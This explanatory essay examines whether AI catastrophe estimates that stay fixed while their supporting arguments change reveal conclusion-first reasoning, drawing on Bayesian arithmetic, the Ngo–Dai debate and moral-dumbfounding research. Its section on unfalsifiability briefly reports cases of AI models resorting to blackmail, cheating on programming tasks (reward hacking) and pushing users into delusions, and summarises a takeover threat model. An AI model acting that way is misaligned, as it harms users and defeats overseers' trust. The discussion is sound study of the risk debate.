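# When AI catastrophe estimates stay fixed while the arguments change: is it a sign of conclusion-first reasoning?

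## What the test says and where it comes from

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence often give a catastrophe estimate, which is their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Many of them call it p(doom). Researchers had shared such estimates among themselves for years, but the estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026, when a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned with a public warning that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed the warning and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Axios also cited older estimates from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20% with no deadline, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario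 Amodei, who put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Other people who follow the same technology expect it to be safe and put the chance of catastrophe near zero.

Both camps give arguments for their numbers, and over the years some of those arguments fail or fall out of favour. Sometimes a person then replaces the arguments and keeps the number. Some observers take this as a sign that the number never depended on the arguments.

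Two invented people show the pattern. In 2016, Maria put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 20%, because she expected AI ability to jump suddenly and leave nobody time to correct a faulty system. By 2026, she has watched AI improve step by step and no longer expects a jump. She now argues that people will gradually lose control by handing over decisions until they cannot take them back, but her estimate is still 20%. Tom put the same chance at 1% in 2016, saying that AI capable of such harm was a century away. In 2026, he thinks it may be a few years away but says it will be easy to control, and his estimate is still 1%.

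### Credences, odds and the basis of a belief

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, and it measures how strongly they believe it. Someone with a credence of 50% that a fair coin will land heads thinks heads and tails are equally likely. Maria's catastrophe estimate is a credence of 20%, and Tom's is 1%.

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so Maria's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and Tom's 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Odds make it easy to state how much a consideration counts, because each piece of evidence multiplies them by a number called its Bayes factor. Suppose that Maria and Tom would both estimate 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, if they had never heard any of these arguments. If Maria gives the sudden jump a Bayes factor of 2.25, her odds become 2.25 to 9, which is 1 to 4, or 20%. If Tom gives the century's delay a Bayes factor of one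 eleventh, his odds become 1 to 99, or 1%.

If both arguments are removed and nothing replaces them, Maria and Tom should both return to 10%. For Maria to be at 20% in 2026, gradual loss of control must also have a factor of 2.25, and Tom's new argument must have a factor of one eleventh. That is possible, but neither of them has said that it happened.

The blogger Liam Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, described how he had assigned probabilities to 11 separate claims about AI and calculated a risk of about 37.5%. This seemed far too high to him, so he applied several discounts, which he called Bayes factors, for biases and for matters his model left out. Together they divided his odds by about 17, which lowered his estimate to 3.38%. A year later his estimate rose to 17.42%, partly because he had revised some of the 11 probabilities, so in this case the estimate did follow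 the arguments. The earlier cut is harder to classify because Robins looked for discounts after he disliked the result, though he was open about it.

Conclusion-first reasoning takes that kind of search further. A person settles on a conclusion and then looks for arguments that support it, like a man who has already decided to buy a certain car and reads the reviews only for praise.

The last term comes from philosophy. The basis of a belief is whatever reasons or causes actually sustain it, as opposed to the reasons the believer offers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* distinguishes the good reasons a person has from the reasons for which the person believes. On the most common view, the reasons for which a person believes something must cause the belief, and they may do so by sustaining it. So if a person gives up a reason but keeps the belief, something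 else was sustaining it.

### Three observations and an inference

The stability test applies this idea to catastrophe estimates. If a person drops or replaces the arguments they gave for an estimate but the estimate stays the same, an observer infers that those arguments were not its basis.

Philosophers make a closely related inference about what a belief rests on. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) describes a "dispositional" account, on which a belief rests on a reason if and only if the person would revise or give up the belief on losing that reason. Maria lost the sudden jump as a reason but kept her estimate at 20%, so by this standard the estimate did not rest on it. On another account, all that matters is whether the argument seemed to her a good reason for the belief. On a third, what matters is what she would say to defend the belief if challenged. On either of these, Maria's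 sincere word in 2016 could settle what her estimate rested on, and what happened to the estimate afterwards would be irrelevant. Anyone who uses the stability test therefore assumes that a belief is based on whatever actually sustains it, regardless of what the believer thinks.

Each of the three observations is also easy to get wrong. The arguments must be the person's own stated reasons, not a simplified case for newspaper readers. An argument counts as dropped only if the person stopped believing it, because people stop mentioning arguments for many other reasons, such as boredom. And the estimates must concern the same event over the same period. Hubinger's figure covers the next ten years, so if he gave the same figure in 2036, it would cover a different ten years and would be little evidence that his estimate had stayed fixed. Tom's case also depends on the deadline. If dangerous AI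 is a century away, that is a good reason to think it will not kill everyone by 2100, but hardly any reason to think it never will.

The word "doom" is also ambiguous. Axios calls it a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, including people using AI to make biological weapons and AI systems slipping out of human control. Two people who give the same number may therefore fear different things, and someone who repeats a number at a later date may fear something different than before.

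### Two posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky

The idea behind the test owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality who was also among the first to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, exactly one of which holds a diamond. Several signs give imperfect evidence about which box it is. For instance, a blue stamp is more common on boxes with diamonds. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A to hire a "clever arguer", who starts by writing at the bottom of a blank sheet that box B contains the diamond. He then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and leaves out every sign that favours A.

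A second person, who is curious, first lists all the signs for both boxes, then weighs them and writes at the bottom of the sheet an 85% probability that the diamond is in box B. The two sheets may read much alike, but if the signs had been different, only the curious person would have written a different conclusion. The higher bid had fixed the clever arguer's conclusion before he wrote any arguments, so the lines he adds above it cannot make it more likely to be right.

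*The Bottom Line* then turns from hired advocates to private thought. A driver hears the brakes squeal, does not want to pay for new ones, and looks for reasons why the car might not need repair. According to the post, the driver's conclusion really came from the rule "Never repair anything expensive", so the driver's safety depends on how good that rule is, not on how good the later reasons are.

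A reader can learn from this what a conclusion is worth if it came first, but not how to tell from the outside whether it did. Yudkowsky came closer to a method in *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008). People who heard his ideas about superintelligence sometimes told him that they had no reason to believe a man without a PhD. He doubted that a PhD would change their minds. He thought they had rejected the idea at once because it reminded them of science fiction or an end-of-the-world cult, and had looked for a justification only when someone asked for one. If he had a PhD, he expected them to object instead that he was not well known in his field or had no tenure. The question to ask such a person is whether they would change their mind if the stated objection went away.

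Yudkowsky offered cases in which he thought the objection did go away. Critics of Eric Drexler, an early advocate of molecular nanotechnology, demanded technical detail and a doctorate. He spent six years supplying both, but Yudkowsky never heard that those critics had changed their minds. One version of the post adds the case of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. Critics said that it wrote no code, so it took part in a software project. They also said that Yudkowsky had no academic credentials, so it made a professor its director of research. Yudkowsky reports that nothing much changed either time, but that association with famous people did seem to raise the institute's standing. These are an interested party's recollections, with no record of who asked for what, so they illustrate the method but are weak evidence about the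 critics.

In the post, Yudkowsky directed the question at people who dismissed the idea of dangerous superintelligence. Observers now ask the same question of people who expect catastrophe, as he does, and it applies to them unchanged.

Yudkowsky's wording differs from the stability test because his "true reason" means whichever causes were decisive when the person first rejected the idea, while the basis of a belief, as defined above, is what sustains it now. For example, Tom may have first dismissed AI risk because it sounded like a film plot, and years later have come to base his 1% on careful work about control. He would then count as reasoning from his conclusion if we asked about 2016, but not if we asked about 2026.

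### Not the basis, motivated, false

People who apply the test draw conclusions of very different strength from it, often without distinguishing between them. The weakest is that the arguments a person gave were not the basis of their estimate. A stronger one is that the belief is probably motivated, meaning that the person holds it because they want to or because they would lose something by giving it up. For example, Maria may have built a career on AI safety, and Tom may own shares in an AI company. The strongest is that the belief is false.

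Finding that the stated arguments were not the basis for an estimate does not directly show that the estimate is motivated. Yudkowsky himself lists nine hidden sources of lasting disagreement, starting with respectable ones: uncommon but well-supported scientific knowledge, long chains of background assumptions, intuitions that are hard to put into words, and patterns learned from experience. "Sheer habits of thought", which need no motive, come later in the list, and emotional commitment and self-deception are near the end. An observer has to rule out most of these sources before concluding that the estimate is motivated, and cannot do so just from the fact that the number stayed fixed.

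The test is even further from showing that a conclusion is false. Someone who starts from a conclusion can still be right. The clever arguer in the auction may be working for the owner of the box with the diamond, and squealing brakes are sometimes fine. *The Bottom Line* closes with a warning about this. Yudkowsky writes that the cleverest arguer in the world may point out that the sun is shining, "and yet it is still probably daytime".

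A well-known example by the philosopher Keith Lehrer, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the same separation. A lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer reads tarot cards and concludes from them that the client is innocent of the eighth. Later he finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows this is correct. The crimes are so horrible, and he wants so badly to think the killer has been caught, that the reasoning alone could not have persuaded him. He believes the client is innocent only because of his faith in the cards. Lehrer held that the reasoning could still give the lawyer knowledge. The philosopher Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing, but neither of them thinks that the lawyer's reliance on the cards makes the client guilty.

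Failing the test does not show that a belief is false. Suppose one person is certain that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 and another is certain that it will not. Both could fail the test by replacing all their arguments and staying certain, yet one of them must be right.

A failed test changes what a listener should do with the person's number. Suppose a listener was at 5%, heard Maria's case, and went up to 8% out of respect for her judgment of the sudden jump. On learning that the jump had no effect on her number, the listener has reason to go back to about 5%, but no reason to go lower. Anyone can still weigh the arguments on their merits, just as the blue stamp on box B is still a sign of a diamond even though a hired man pointed it out.

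### One person or a whole field

Everything so far concerns one person observed at two dates. Much of the suspicion about AI risk concerns groups, and the same three observations support much weaker conclusions about a group. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Richard Ngo (2019) was warning about a field's conclusions when he discussed changing reasons.

Suppose a field has ten researchers, who all put the chance of AI catastrophe at 20% because they expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities. That argument fails, and all ten cut their estimates to 2% and leave for other work. Ten newcomers replace them, each at 20% because they expect gradual loss of control. The field's typical estimate is still 20%, although its arguments have changed completely and everyone whose argument failed updated as they should have. The average hasn't fallen because the people who lowered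 their estimates have left. The same thing can happen among sceptics, if those who come to fear AI stop counting as sceptics and new ones with new reasons replace them.

People who are worried about AI make similar complaints. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to discussions of AI safety, has written that he is puzzled to see philosophers' public estimates of existential risk from AI still at around 10%, although events have gone close to the worst he had expected. His complaint is about estimates that didn't change after bad news, while the stability test is about estimates that didn't change after the arguments for them were dropped. He is also comparing the philosophers' estimates with his own expectations, and a philosopher who had already expected events to go this badly would have no reason to change their estimate.

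Yudkowsky's example of the institute and its critics has the same weakness. The people who asked for code may have been satisfied when they got it, while others, who had never cared about code, went on objecting to the missing credentials. To the institute, this would look like a single critic who kept switching objections. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to record in advance what each named critic said would change their mind, then follow those critics to see whether it did.

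## The case that a fixed estimate exposes the real basis

Ngo wrote his warning in January 2019, after attending a Future of Life Institute conference on advanced AI. He was surprised by the variety of reasons people there gave for caring about AI safety. He had heard several of them before but had taken them for parts of one idea. Now he counted at least six serious arguments, and a person could accept any one while rejecting the rest.

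The most specific was that an AI which pursues its goal insatiably would be dangerous. Another was that nobody knows how to give an AI the goal its makers intend. Others concerned people: careless or malicious users might do great harm with AI, and perhaps no human being would behave well with enough power in a strange enough situation. (Ngo later came to see several of the six as versions of a single argument.)

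Ngo accepted that more arguments for a claim usually make it more likely, but he thought that quality matters much more than quantity, because weak arguments are easy to invent and one strong argument can outweigh all of them. He wrote that a field keeping its conclusions while its reasons change is "a warning sign for motivated cognition" (conclusion-first reasoning with a motive behind it), especially if people in the field treat those conclusions as socially important. He called this pattern weak evidence, and pointed out that people in the 1930s could have feared nuclear weapons for several unrelated reasons and been right.

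He did not explain why an unchanged conclusion should be suspicious at all. The best explanation is arithmetical.

### What losing an argument should cost

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Her main reason is an argument with a Bayes factor of 6. She then accepts that the argument fails. To take it out of her estimate, she divides her odds by 6, which gives 1 to 24, or 4%.

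A sceptic puts the same chance at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, because of an argument that had cut his odds tenfold. When he gives up that argument, he has to multiply his odds by 10, which makes them 10 to 99, or about 9%.

The researcher's estimate should fall by 16 percentage points and the sceptic's should rise by only 8, so an observer may easily overlook a sceptic who should have changed his estimate but didn't. Yet the sceptic's odds should change by a factor of 10 and the researcher's by a factor of only 6, so he has more to explain if he still says 1% than she does if she still says 20%.

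Like Maria and Tom, either of them can honestly keep the same estimate by finding a new argument as strong as the old one. A new argument with a factor of 3 would bring the researcher to only 11%, and one with a factor of 12 would bring her to 33%. The first argument's failure doesn't make it likely that the second will be exactly as strong, so people who trust the test regard an unchanged number as a suspicious coincidence.

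Conclusion-first reasoning would explain the coincidence. Someone who wants to stay at 20% looks for new arguments when the old one fails and stops once the estimate is back at 20%, so the search ends there almost regardless of the evidence. A person trying to find the right estimate would have no reason to stop at any particular number.

An argument the researcher already knew cannot easily make up the difference either. If she had counted it properly from the start, her 20% already included it, and losing the other argument still lowers her estimate to 4%. To return to 20%, she needs a new reason or one she had given too little weight. If the two arguments overlap, though, losing one lowers her estimate by less than its separate weight suggests.

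This case holds only if the lost argument mattered to the estimate. If its factor had been 1.2, losing it would have lowered the researcher's estimate from 20% to about 17%, and someone who uses round numbers might still say 20%. Unless people publish their weights, observers have to guess them from how prominently each argument featured, and the argument a person repeats most may just be the easiest to explain.

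### How much suspicion is justified

A fixed estimate is evidence about how the person reasons, so an observer can give it a Bayes factor. To do that, the observer compares two kinds of people who have lost an important argument. One is a conclusion-first reasoner, and the other is an argument-follower, whose estimate depends on the evidence and arguments they have.

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that someone is a conclusion-first reasoner, or odds of 3 to 7. Suppose also that conclusion-first reasoners keep their estimate 90% of the time after losing an argument, while argument-followers do so 30% of the time. Conclusion-first reasoners are then three times as likely to keep their estimate, so seeing a fixed estimate raises the observer's odds to 9 to 7, or a 56% chance.

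If argument-followers keep their number 70% of the time, the Bayes factor drops to about 1.3, and the suspicion rises only from 30% to about 36%. The table shows the results for other values of that 70% rate, assuming an initial suspicion of 30% and conclusion-first reasoners who keep their number 90% of the time.

| How often argument-followers stay put | Bayes factor of a fixed estimate | Suspicion if the estimate stays fixed | Suspicion if the estimate changes |
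|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 79% | 5% |
| 30% | 3 | 56% | 6% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 44% | 8% |
| 70% | 1.3 | 36% | 13% |
| 90% | 1 | 30% | 30% |

These percentages are only illustrations, but they show where defenders and critics of the test disagree. Both can accept that a conclusion-first reasoner rarely changes their estimate, but they differ on how often someone who follows the arguments keeps the same one. Defenders think this is rare, because an honest person who loses an important argument would return to the same estimate only if a new argument happened to make up the difference. Critics think it happens often, because the person may have evidence they never stated, other reasons that were sufficient anyway, or an argument that lost only its details and kept its core.

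The last column shows how much a changed estimate counts against conclusion-first reasoning. If people who follow the arguments keep the same estimate 30% of the time, a fixed estimate multiplies the odds of conclusion-first reasoning by 3, but a changed estimate divides them by 7. Even in the 70% row, where a fixed estimate barely changes the odds, a changed one cuts them by more than half. An observer who remembers only the fixed estimates therefore ignores the more informative evidence.

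A defender of the test can strengthen the case by pointing to repetition. Suppose someone loses three important arguments and keeps the same estimate each time. If the occasions were independent, the 30% row would give a combined factor of 27 and a suspicion of 92%, while the 70% row would give only 48%. But they are probably not independent, because a single good unstated reason would justify keeping the estimate all three times. The second and third occasions therefore add less evidence than the first.

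The result also depends on the observer's initial suspicion. In the 30% row, an observer who began at 5% would end at 14%, so judging by the fixed estimate alone, the person is still probably not reasoning from the conclusion. Money, reputation and friendships belong in the starting figure, since they are reasons to suspect someone before checking whether their estimate changed.

### Wei Dai's reply to Ngo

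The first version of Ngo's warning was closer to an accusation. He wrote of "your conclusions" and "your reasons", and described the danger of insatiable AI as the main thesis of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom when they founded the field. Dai replied in the comments that this was unfair if it referred to those two and others involved from the start.

Dai said that many of the supposedly new arguments were old. People had raised them in the early discussions but had not written them up clearly, or had emphasized them less than the argument about insatiable AI. His first example was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Dai said the proposal showed that Yudkowsky already took seriously the worry that humans are themselves unsafe. Even earlier, Yudkowsky had described a "SysOp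 Scenario", in which an AI would in effect replace the laws of physics with its own rules, partly to remove weak points in the real laws.

Dai's third example was the early interest in a "singleton", a single power in charge of the whole world. He wrote that he and others were interested partly because they feared that competition among many AI systems might lead to unavoidably bad outcomes, which is close to an argument that Ngo had listed separately. Outsiders might think the only reason was that people expected one AI to race ahead of all the others.

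Dai gave another example, an argument of his own that Ngo's list left out. He argued that a good long-term future seems to require right answers to philosophical questions that people find very hard, so there are many ways to go wrong even if the engineering succeeds. He had been making this argument since the early days, "apparently not very successfully". If it became popular ten years later, a newcomer could easily mistake it for a new argument brought in to replace one that had failed.

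Dai's reply is a good answer to the charge that people made up new reasons as the old ones failed, and anyone can check it against the dates of the early writings. It is less good at explaining why the estimates stayed fixed. If the early researchers had already counted these other arguments, giving up the argument about insatiable AI should still have lowered their estimates. The reply justifies a fixed estimate only if they never gave that argument up, or if it had never contributed much to the estimate.

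Ngo apologised, said that he had meant to assess the field as a whole, and rewrote the passage. He also listed the changes he had in mind, cautioning that he was new to the field and might be wrong about its history. He thought researchers had come to worry more about how to give an AI the intended goal, and less about an AI that repeatedly improves itself. More of them expected gradual progress, and they paid more attention to the dangers of systems built by familiar methods. Critics had also raised significant objections to the arguments that an advanced AI would pursue its goals insatiably.

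Ngo offered three explanations, which could all be partly true. First, the founders might have kept their views while newcomers, drawn in by the original arguments, came to reject them and developed others. Second, some founders might have changed their minds. Third, the founders might have overstated some of their beliefs, or other people might have misunderstood them, so that only the emphasis had changed. Ngo would have been surprised if any one of these accounted for most of the changes. He thought the first two were weak evidence against the importance of AI safety, though neither reflected badly on anyone.

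Of these groups, only the founders who changed their minds could fail the stability test, and Ngo's list does not name anyone who gave up an argument but kept the same estimate.

Another participant in the discussion thought the shift was mostly one of emphasis. They suggested that early writers needed self-improving AI to explain how a system people could build would become powerful enough to take over the world, and that this step became unnecessary as AI improved and it became more plausible that people could build such a powerful system directly. That is an innocent reason to stop using the argument, but a danger that requires one step fewer should look more likely than before, so the suggestion explains the dropped argument better than the unchanged estimate.

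Dai then objected more generally that even an important field will have some newcomers who disagree and some founders who change their minds, so these count against a field only if there are more of them than one would expect in an important one. He agreed that the changes were real and not just a matter of emphasis, but saw no more than he would expect if AI safety mattered.

Ngo answered that there is nothing special about the expected amount of change. He had found more changes than he had thought there were, which lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". That slightly lowered his confidence that AI safety is important. Dai realised he had misread Ngo, and agreed that someone who discovers more change than they thought there was should lose some confidence. He asked why Ngo had thought there had been less.

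Ngo was right about the expected amount of change. Suppose that 40% of important fields and 60% of unimportant ones would change as much as this one did. Someone who was 70% confident that AI safety is important should then drop to about 61%, even if they would expect exactly this amount of change in an important field, because this much change is more common in unimportant fields. But they should make that reduction only once. Dai had watched the arguments develop, so Ngo's list contained little that he had not already taken into account.

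### A theory that fits every observation

Critics also accuse people who expect catastrophe of making every new observation fit a theory they already hold. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if companies train AI by anything like present methods, it will have goals alien to human ones and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that no observation seems able to count against this theory. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work in the long term, so they have a commercial interest in being right.

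Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares, who were writing about the subject long before chatbots existed, did not foresee today's language models or how easily companies would get such capable systems to act friendly. When critics raised this, the two "consistently argued that their theories were always compatible with the new evidence". Barnett and colleagues do not claim to know whether the pair reinterpreted their old claims or had always kept them vague, but they say that either way the theory explains events only afterwards.

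Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendly behaviour is weak evidence about its goals, because companies train it repeatedly until it acts friendly. Barnett and colleagues respond with the example of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The coworker could have many motives, including a plan to poison everyone, but nobody should take that possibility seriously without specific evidence.

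In the book's online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour by AI as evidence for their theory of alien goals. They list six kinds of case, including a model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on programming tasks, and chatbots that drove users into delusions. If such behaviour supports the theory, good behaviour must count against it, at least a little. Suppose, for example, that we would expect bad behaviour in 10% of tests if their theory is right and in 1% if a more hopeful theory is right. One bad result would then multiply the odds of their theory by 10, while one good result would lower them by only about 9%. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently treat a single friendly conversation as weak evidence against their theory, but a long run of independent good results would add up.

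A similar criticism applies to Barnett and colleagues. They say that all six kinds of bad behaviour are typical of humans and so fit a theory of "human drives" better. Both sides found support in the same list for what they already believed.

Some of the cases may not favour either side. One Effective Altruism Forum commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues pointed out that researchers had seen programs cheat long before Yudkowsky wrote about the danger. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned rewards for heading towards a target and lost nothing for heading away from it, so it rode in circles. Anyone who knew that result would have expected some cheating from later models, whatever they thought about alien goals.

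This accusation differs from the one behind the stability test. Barnett and colleagues describe people who keep both their argument and their conclusion, and who absorb new evidence into the argument. Someone who defended a single argument for twenty years could not fail the stability test, but could still be guilty of this. Both accusations involve the suspicion that nothing could have changed the conclusion.

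In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. responds to the essay passage by passage. To the complaint that all evidence is made to fit the theory, S.K. replies that nobody knows of a goal that would be safe to give a very powerful AI. That defends the conclusion without naming anything that would count against it. More usefully, S.K. says elsewhere in the reply that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model would gain nothing by trying. If so, we should expect present models not to try under either theory, and the fact that they haven't is not evidence for either one. The decisive evidence may then come only when AI is already dangerous.

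In an older exchange in the comments on *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, 1a3orn raised the same problem. 1a3orn complained that Yudkowsky's institute was more than 99% sure of doom, supposedly because of a deep understanding of intelligence, yet made no unusual predictions about anything that would happen before then. 1a3orn said that someone who predicts an asteroid will hit the Earth should be able to tell people where in the sky to look for it beforehand.

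Another commenter replied that people worried about AI had made such predictions. About ten years earlier, they had said that human-level AI would arrive within a lifetime, that it would act on its own rather than as a mere tool, and that companies would sacrifice safety in a race to build it. The commenter considered these predictions risky compared with the views of people who expected none of this, but said they could not settle the argument with people who expected all of it and still thought things would turn out well. If two theories lead to the same predictions, the commenter argued, neither is more falsifiable than the other, and people have to compare them in other ways, such as by the quality of the arguments and the simplicity of the models.

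The reply is correct about evidence. If two theories make an observation equally likely, its Bayes factor is 1, and it supports neither. But the reply does not explain how anyone became 99% sure, and someone who is 99% sure that AI will be safe has the same difficulty. Barnett and colleagues at least make a claim that people can check. They say that developers make AI safer by releasing it, noticing faults and correcting them, and that this made models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If stronger models became steadily harder to control despite such corrections, that would count against their claim.

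Much of the discussion under *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum was about money. Nick Laing found it hard to read the essay as written in good faith when its authors' business, Mechanize, depends on speeding up AI. Yarrow Bouchard answered that this logic "cuts both ways", since Yudkowsky's institute pays him $600,000 a year and would probably lose its donors if he announced that the risk was low. Thomas Kwa thought Barnett, a co-author of the essay, had a much stronger financial incentive, because Yudkowsky could earn similar money elsewhere, while Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded.

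Barnett agreed that he stood to gain far more from his views than Yudkowsky did from his. But he said he had argued against fears of AI in hundreds of comments and posts since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. This is good evidence that his views did not come from the company, but weaker evidence about why he still holds them, because he now has a strong incentive not to change his mind.

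In his defence, Yudkowsky said he had already changed his institute's public mission twice. In 2001, he realised that making AI safe might be a problem in its own right, and told the main donor, who had been paying for an attempt to build powerful AI as fast as possible. In the early 2020s, he announced that technical safety work would not be finished in time, and the institute turned mostly to warning the public. The second change made his message more alarming, so it is weak evidence that he could ever conclude the danger is small. The first is better evidence in his favour, because he gave up a conclusion that his main donor was paying him to act on.

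## The reply from tacit evidence

Dai's answer to Ngo was about arguments that people already held but had not written up. A bolder defence of a fixed estimate appeals to evidence that people cannot write up because they do not know exactly what it is. Both are tacit evidence, meaning unstated evidence that shapes a person's judgment. If an estimate rests on tacit evidence, the arguments a person gives for it are attempts to explain a judgment they have already made, and those arguments can fail even if the judgment is sound.

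The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about decisions they had made under pressure. In *Sources of Power* (1998), he describes a lieutenant who led his crew into a house to put out what looked like a kitchen fire. They sprayed it with water, but it didn't die down as he expected. He felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about, and the floor had muffled the sound. The lieutenant attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. Klein concluded that he had noticed that the living room was too hot for a small kitchen fire and that the fire was too quiet.

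Suppose the lieutenant had told his crew that the smoke was the wrong colour, and a colleague had shown him that the colour was normal. He would have lost his argument, but he should still have left the house.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that we can pick out a friend's face among thousands of strangers, but most of us cannot say how we do it. A woman who says she recognised her brother by his nose may be wrong about the nose but right that he is her brother.

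Maria could defend her estimate in the same way. She has spent ten years reading about AI, talking to the people who build it and watching companies deal with its faults, and has formed the impression that people will not stay in control. She tried to explain this impression in 2016 with the sudden jump and in 2026 with gradual loss of control. If the whole Bayes factor of 2.25 that took her from 10% to 20% came from the impression, the failure of her first explanation gave her no reason to change her estimate. Tom can say that both his arguments were attempts to put into words his sense of how slowly the world changes and how often people exaggerate what a new technology will do.

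People who give this reply concede that their estimate was not based on the arguments they stated, but deny that the belief is motivated. The lieutenant did not want the floor to collapse, and Yudkowsky's list of respectable sources of disagreement includes intuitions that are hard to put into words. If many honest people rely on tacit evidence, a fixed estimate is weak evidence against any one of them.

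Even so, a run of failed explanations should lower Maria's confidence in her impression. Suppose she is 75% sure that it reflects something real. Suppose also that people with sound impressions find an explanation that survives criticism in half of their attempts, and people with unsound impressions do so in a quarter of theirs. One failure should then lower her confidence to 67%, and three should lower it to 47%. The fall would be smaller if all three failures came from the same difficulty in finding the right words.

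### Verdicts that survive their reasons

The best-known experiment in which people kept a judgment after losing their reasons for it concerned moral judgments. In *Moral dumbfounding* (2000), Björklund, Haidt and Murphy gave students at the University of Virginia five tasks. One was a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday, use two forms of contraception, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Another was about a woman who works in a pathology laboratory and eats a piece of a corpse. They wrote both stories to rule out the harms people usually cite.

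In two other tasks, the students had to decide whether to drink juice after the experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it, and whether to sell him their soul for two dollars, in a document marked as not a legal contract. In the fifth task, included for comparison, they had to say whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, a question with obvious reasons on both sides.

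The experimenter argued against whatever the students said. When they worried that the siblings might have a deformed child, he reminded them of the contraception. The share of students who thought that what the siblings did was acceptable rose from 20% to 32%, so only about one in seven of those who had objected changed their minds. Many of the others gave up one reason after another and finally said that it was just wrong, or that they could not explain why. Students said such things least often about Heinz. The researchers used the term moral dumbfounding for when a person stubbornly keeps a moral judgment and is puzzled to find no reasons for it.

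Jonathan Haidt, one of the researchers, concluded that a gut reaction produces the verdict and that people look for reasons afterwards. In an interview with Sommers (2005), he said that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are "completely separate processes".

This influential study offers limited evidence. McHugh (2018), in *"It's wrong but I can't explain why!" Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement*, points out that the study had a final sample of 30 students, that it never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and that the researchers did not report how many students they counted as dumbfounded. At the end, 68% still objected to the siblings' behaviour, but that figure is only an upper limit on the share who were dumbfounded, because some may have had good reasons.

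In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) doubted that students believed nobody came to harm in the story of the siblings Julie and Mark. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the siblings keeping their secret, but only about 25 for their relationship not suffering and 20 for there being no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

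The researchers then interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 objected to what the siblings did. The interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody who heard this changed their verdict, but 17 students dropped at least one of their reasons, and 15 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 said afterwards that they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out the contradiction to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they had been wrong to disown their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if harm were impossible.

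This could easily happen in an argument about AI. If someone asks Maria to assume that companies will test every model thoroughly, she may stop mentioning careless companies and turn to another argument, even though she never believed the assumption. An observer would think she had dropped an argument she still holds.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students several times over a semester. Only 14 of them both believed that the siblings came to no harm and thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. These 14 had no reason to object, and just four had objected. In interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, another changed her principle, and a third said he had only meant that society disapproves. That left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

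In the same figures, about 32 of the 39 students who had a reason to object did object, compared with 4 of the 14 who had none, so the students' verdicts matched their reasons fairly closely. But the verdicts may have produced the reasons, since Royzman and colleagues accept that people who think an act is wrong may infer that it must do harm.

Later researchers have found dumbfounding more often than Royzman did. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) repeated the interviews and found that people admitted having no reason 17% of the time. In computer versions of the task, the rate was 20% among college students and 16% among people recruited online.

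In another paper, *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues objected that people may accept a reason a researcher offers without having based their verdict on it. They therefore credited participants with a reason only if the participants had also stated it in their own words. In a second study, participants also had to apply harm-based reasons consistently to other situations. The researchers still found dumbfounding under these stricter rules.

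Neither method can identify tacit evidence. Royzman's method counts any reason people accept when prompted, even one that may never have occurred to them. McHugh's counts only reasons people can state, so someone who has a good reason but can't put it into words is treated as having none.

The anthropologists Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, think that the original students may have been in this position. In the villages in Madagascar where they have worked, people regard incest as a calamity for the whole community but cannot explain why. Astuti and Bloch believe that the villagers are thinking about what would become of society if nobody had to respect the rules of kinship. They suggest that the American students had a similar worry, while the experimenter kept asking about two individuals. If so, his rebuttals did not address their concern. Astuti and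 Bloch did not test this on any students, but their account shows how a person could have a reasonable concern and still be unable to answer any of the rebuttals.

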